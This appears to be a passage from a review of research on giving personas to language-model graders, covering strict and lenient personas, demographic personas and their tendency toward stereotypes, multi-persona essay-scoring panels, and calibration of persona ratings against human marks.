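Most schools would set a persona by describing it in words. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) did this with five small open models, which judged whether answers to mathematics, science and general questions were correct. The answers came from two models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the graders. The graders always saw a reference solution or the right answer. Each grader made 64,824 judgements under each of six personas, including a strict one and a lenient one.

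Personas barely changed the accuracy of the best graders. When Qwen3-14B gave a one-word verdict, its accuracy varied by only 0.08 percentage points between personas. But Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% under the lenient persona, whose instructions were to forgive errors and award partial credit. When Phi-4-mini reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% under the strict persona.

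Laddha and colleagues warn that longer reasoning can make a grader more sensitive to its persona. It did in three of the five models, but the other two became less sensitive. In Llama, one of those two, the gap between the best and worst personas shrank from 10.5 points to 6.2.

Accuracy can also hide a change in severity. If a strict persona makes a grader wrongly reject ten more answers and wrongly accept ten fewer, its accuracy stays the same. A persona also has little room to change a right-or-wrong verdict. A student who solves 2(x + 3) = 14 by writing "2x + 3 = 14, so x = 5.5" has the wrong answer whoever marks it (the right one is 4), but graders can disagree about how much credit the method deserves. The strict wording in the computer vision exam made grading worse on this kind of partial credit.

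### Judging as a member of a group

A demographic persona is harder to get right, because it should bring the model's judgements closer to those of real people in the group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether it does in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. Models used a five-point scale to rate the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of workplace emails. The study did not test school grading. Its rating questions have no right answers, and groups of people can differ in how they answer them.

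The data consisted of 7,210 texts with more than 43,000 ratings from 971 people, who had given their gender, age, race and education. The researchers compared raters by gender (men and women), race (Asian, Black and White), education (three levels) and age (eight brackets). They left out non-binary and Hispanic raters because there were too few. They tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, first with no persona and then with a persona of one or two characteristics, as in "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White."

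For each text, they compared the probability that a model gave each of the five ratings with the share of the group that chose it. Average ratings would have hidden differences between groups. For example, four men and four women gave the same average offensiveness rating to a comment about men making laws on women's bodies, but the men all chose the second or third point on the scale, while two of the women chose the lowest and one chose the highest.

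The similarity score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |P_k - Q_k|$$

where $P_k$ is the model's probability for the lowest $k$ ratings together and $Q_k$ is the share of the group that chose one of them. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale. For that comment, the women's ratings and those of Llama 3.1 70B were:

| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) | Similarity to the women |
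|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | |
| Llama, no persona | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 0.64 |
| Llama as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.67 |

The persona brought the model's ratings slightly closer to the women's, but the ratings were wrong in a different way. With no persona, the model put too much weight on the upper half of the scale. With the persona of a woman, it rated the comment hardly offensive, while a quarter of the real women rated it very offensive.

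### Whom the personas helped

Without a persona, the models generally matched White and college-educated raters best, and matched men and women equally well. Among instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions, as chatbots are), similarity was on average 0.047 higher for White raters than for Black raters.

Adding a persona improved five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, left two unchanged and made five worse. The average effect was close to zero, but it differed between groups. Personas made the models' ratings more similar to those of White raters and men, and less similar to those of Asian raters, women and especially Black raters. Telling a model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.033 overall and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The largest drop was 0.087, for Black women on offensiveness, which is equivalent to moving every rating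 by about a third of a point on the five-point scale. On politeness, the personas did not lower similarity for any minority group.

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the personas moved the models towards stereotypes. The table shows the evidence for offensiveness, scored from 0 to 1. If a persona worked perfectly, its two figures would be equal.

| Group | How far the group's ratings were from the overall human average | How far the persona moved instruction-tuned models |
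|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The figures for women fit a stereotype well, since real women rated almost exactly at the average but the persona made the models more easily offended. For Black raters, the persona moved the models in the right direction but about 50% too far. Overshooting alone would not have made the models worse at matching Black raters, because a model that started at the human average would have ended 0.028 away from Black raters' average, compared with 0.052 without the persona.

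The loss seems to depend on where the models started. The more a persona raised the instruction-tuned models' offensiveness ratings, the less similar they became to human ratings. On politeness, the models started far too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for humans, so personas that raised their ratings tended to help. But only 5 of the 11 personas moved the models in the direction in which the group actually differed. So a persona can improve agreement with human judges by correcting a model's severity, without reproducing anyone's point of view.

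The researchers suspect that instruction-tuning causes the uneven effects, because personas helped 10 of the 11 base models (the versions before that training), and helped them for every group. This is plausible, but the base models also matched human raters less well without a persona, so they had more room to improve. Larger models matched people better overall but did not benefit more from personas.

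Testing only one way of describing a person can give misleading results, as *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* found for descriptions of users. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated their test with an interview in which the model introduced itself as a member of the group. For instruction-tuned models, the average effect was more negative than with the original wording, and the effect was negative for all 16 groups, so the harm did not depend on that wording.

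A mark is not supposed to depend on the marker's race or gender, so it is unclear what purpose a demographic persona would serve in grading. One use would be to predict how teachers from a particular group would react to an essay. The results on offensiveness suggest that such predictions would be unreliable, most of all for Black teachers.

### Few direct tests on student work

It is very hard to find experiments that give a grader a race, gender, age or nationality and compare the marks it gives to student work. The closest is *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026), which combined ten racial or ethnic labels, four age ranges and two genders into 80 personas. It had four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters sort 290 essays into "argumentative" and "harmful". Two of those models, Mistral and Qwen2, had written the essays,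 so this was not student work, and the models gave the essays labels rather than marks.

Whether a racial persona helped depended on the model. Every racial persona made Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 better at the task and made Mistral worse. With Llama 3, only the "Black" and "White" personas helped. The largest gain was about seven points on the F1 score, a 100-point accuracy measure.

Kim and colleagues interpret this as racial bias, especially for the words "Black" and "White". But both personas were among the best in all four models, which a stereotype about either group's competence would not produce. The models may just handle the more common labels better. The gains over no persona are also uncertain, because the persona prompt defined the two categories and one of the two basic prompts did not. If the researchers compared the persona prompt with that basic prompt, the definitions could account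 for some of the gains.

*EDUBIAS* (Rooein, Benedetto and Hovy, 2026) comes closer to ordinary marking. Six models assessed 40 essays with no persona, after being given a simulated user's earlier conversations, and after being told that user's age, gender, education and social class directly. The 200 simulated users were modelled on real survey respondents. The public description of the dataset gives no results. It is also unclear from the description whether the user is the teacher or the student, so this may not be a test of grader personas.

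### Panels of teacher personas

Some systems score each essay with several personas, in the hope that different teachers will notice different things. Jang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents at the Roundtable*, had a model invent four evaluators to suit each essay, such as a middle school teacher for an eighth-grader's work. Each evaluator wrote its own rubric with three criteria and scored the essay. The model then wrote a discussion between the four, and a moderator gave the final score.

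On essays from the ASAP collection, the panels agreed with human scores considerably more than the same models did when asked for a rationale and a score. QWK rose from 0.364 to 0.483 with GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.370 to 0.499 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. These figures are still modest, and on one of the eight essay tasks the panels reached only 0.23 and 0.16.

The personas may not have caused the gain. With GPT-4.1-mini, the panel reached about 0.44 without discussion, so over 60% of the gain came from the separate evaluations. Giving each of the same four evaluators three criteria instead of one improved agreement by 22.9%. A single grader with no persona and 12 criteria might therefore do nearly as well, but the experiment did not test this.

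*Specialists or Generalists?* (Idowu and Almasoud, 2026) compared a panel of graders with a single grader more directly, using GPT-5.1 on 450 school essays. The panel had separate specialists for content, structure and language, each told to ignore the other areas, and a chairman who decided the final score from 1 to 6.

| Grader | QWK, rubric only | QWK, rubric and 12 graded examples |
|---|---|---|
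| Single grader | 0.566 | 0.717 |
| Panel | 0.592 | 0.745 |

The panel raised QWK by less than 0.03, which could be due to chance with 450 essays, and it took four requests per essay instead of one. Adding 12 human-graded examples to the prompt raised QWK by about 0.15 for both.

The panel was better at recognising the weakest essays. With examples, it correctly scored 22 of the 30 essays that humans had given a 1, while the single grader correctly scored 14. Idowu and Almasoud attribute this to a rule that the final score had to be 1 if any specialist gave a 1. A 2 from any specialist limited the final score to 2 or 3.

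That rule could be unfair to students writing in a second language. If the language specialist gave a 2 to an essay with an excellent argument, the chairman could not award more than a 3, whatever score the content specialist gave. The rule builds a kind of halo effect into the grading. Idowu and Almasoud did not compare results for English learners.

Panels help even less with simple verdicts. In the experiment by Laddha and colleagues, the best three-model jury was 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single grader, because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes. Models that debated were less accurate than the strongest member alone.

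### Agreement within a panel

Discussion can make a panel of graders look more reliable than it is. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), three different models, rather than personas, marked oral exams out of 20 and then reconsidered after seeing one another's assessments. In the autumn 2025 exams, all three agreed on 29% of rubric scores before this step and 74% after it.

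After the discussion, Gemini fell from 16.3 to 15.0, Claude rose from 13.0 to 13.9 and GPT-5 rose from 13.7 to 14.0. The paper argues that the models made substantive revisions rather than compromises, because Gemini, the most lenient, moved furthest. But Gemini also started furthest from the average, so it would have moved furthest in a compromise too. The average was 14.3 both before and after, so the discussion did not change the panel's overall severity. Agreement between models is also not evidence that they agree with human examiners.

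### Calibrating each persona against human marks

Wu and Henriksson recommend testing a persona on answers that people have already graded, then adjusting or rejecting it if it moves the average grade far from the unsteered grader's. Comparing the persona's grades directly with the human marks would be better. Without steering, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B differed by almost a quarter of the scale on the same answers, so at least one of them was a poor standard.

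Each persona also needs a separate check for each kind of task. If a warm persona adds 0.3 to English marks and nothing to science marks, its average shift is 0.15. Subtracting 0.15 from every mark would then leave English marks 0.15 too high and science marks 0.15 too low. The sample should also include both strong and weak answers, because a lenient persona can't raise an answer that already has full marks.

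If a school only wants to know the average mark its teachers would give, it can combine a persona's ratings with a smaller number of human ones. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a method for this, though they tested it on simulated data and ratings of chatbot conversations, not on schoolwork:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t} \hat{\mu}_i + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s} \hat{\alpha}_j\,(Y_j - \hat{\mu}_j)$$

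The first part averages $\hat{\mu}_i$, the human rating predicted using the persona's rating, over all $N_t$ items of interest. The second part corrects this average using $N_s$ items that people have rated. $Y_j$ is the human rating, and the weight $\hat{\alpha}_j$ is larger for kinds of items and raters that are scarce in that sample. If the predictions for 500 essays average 7.0, and teachers rated a representative sample of 50 essays 0.4 lower than predicted on average, the estimate is 6.6.

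The method is "doubly robust" because it works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. In the researchers' tests, persona ratings alone gave misleading estimates. The method assumes that people with the same characteristics would rate the same item similarly in both samples. It estimates an average, so it can't correct an individual student's mark.

To find out whether a persona changes how a grader treats different students, a school can run a matched-pair test with the persona on and again with it off. Calibration does not reveal such a change.
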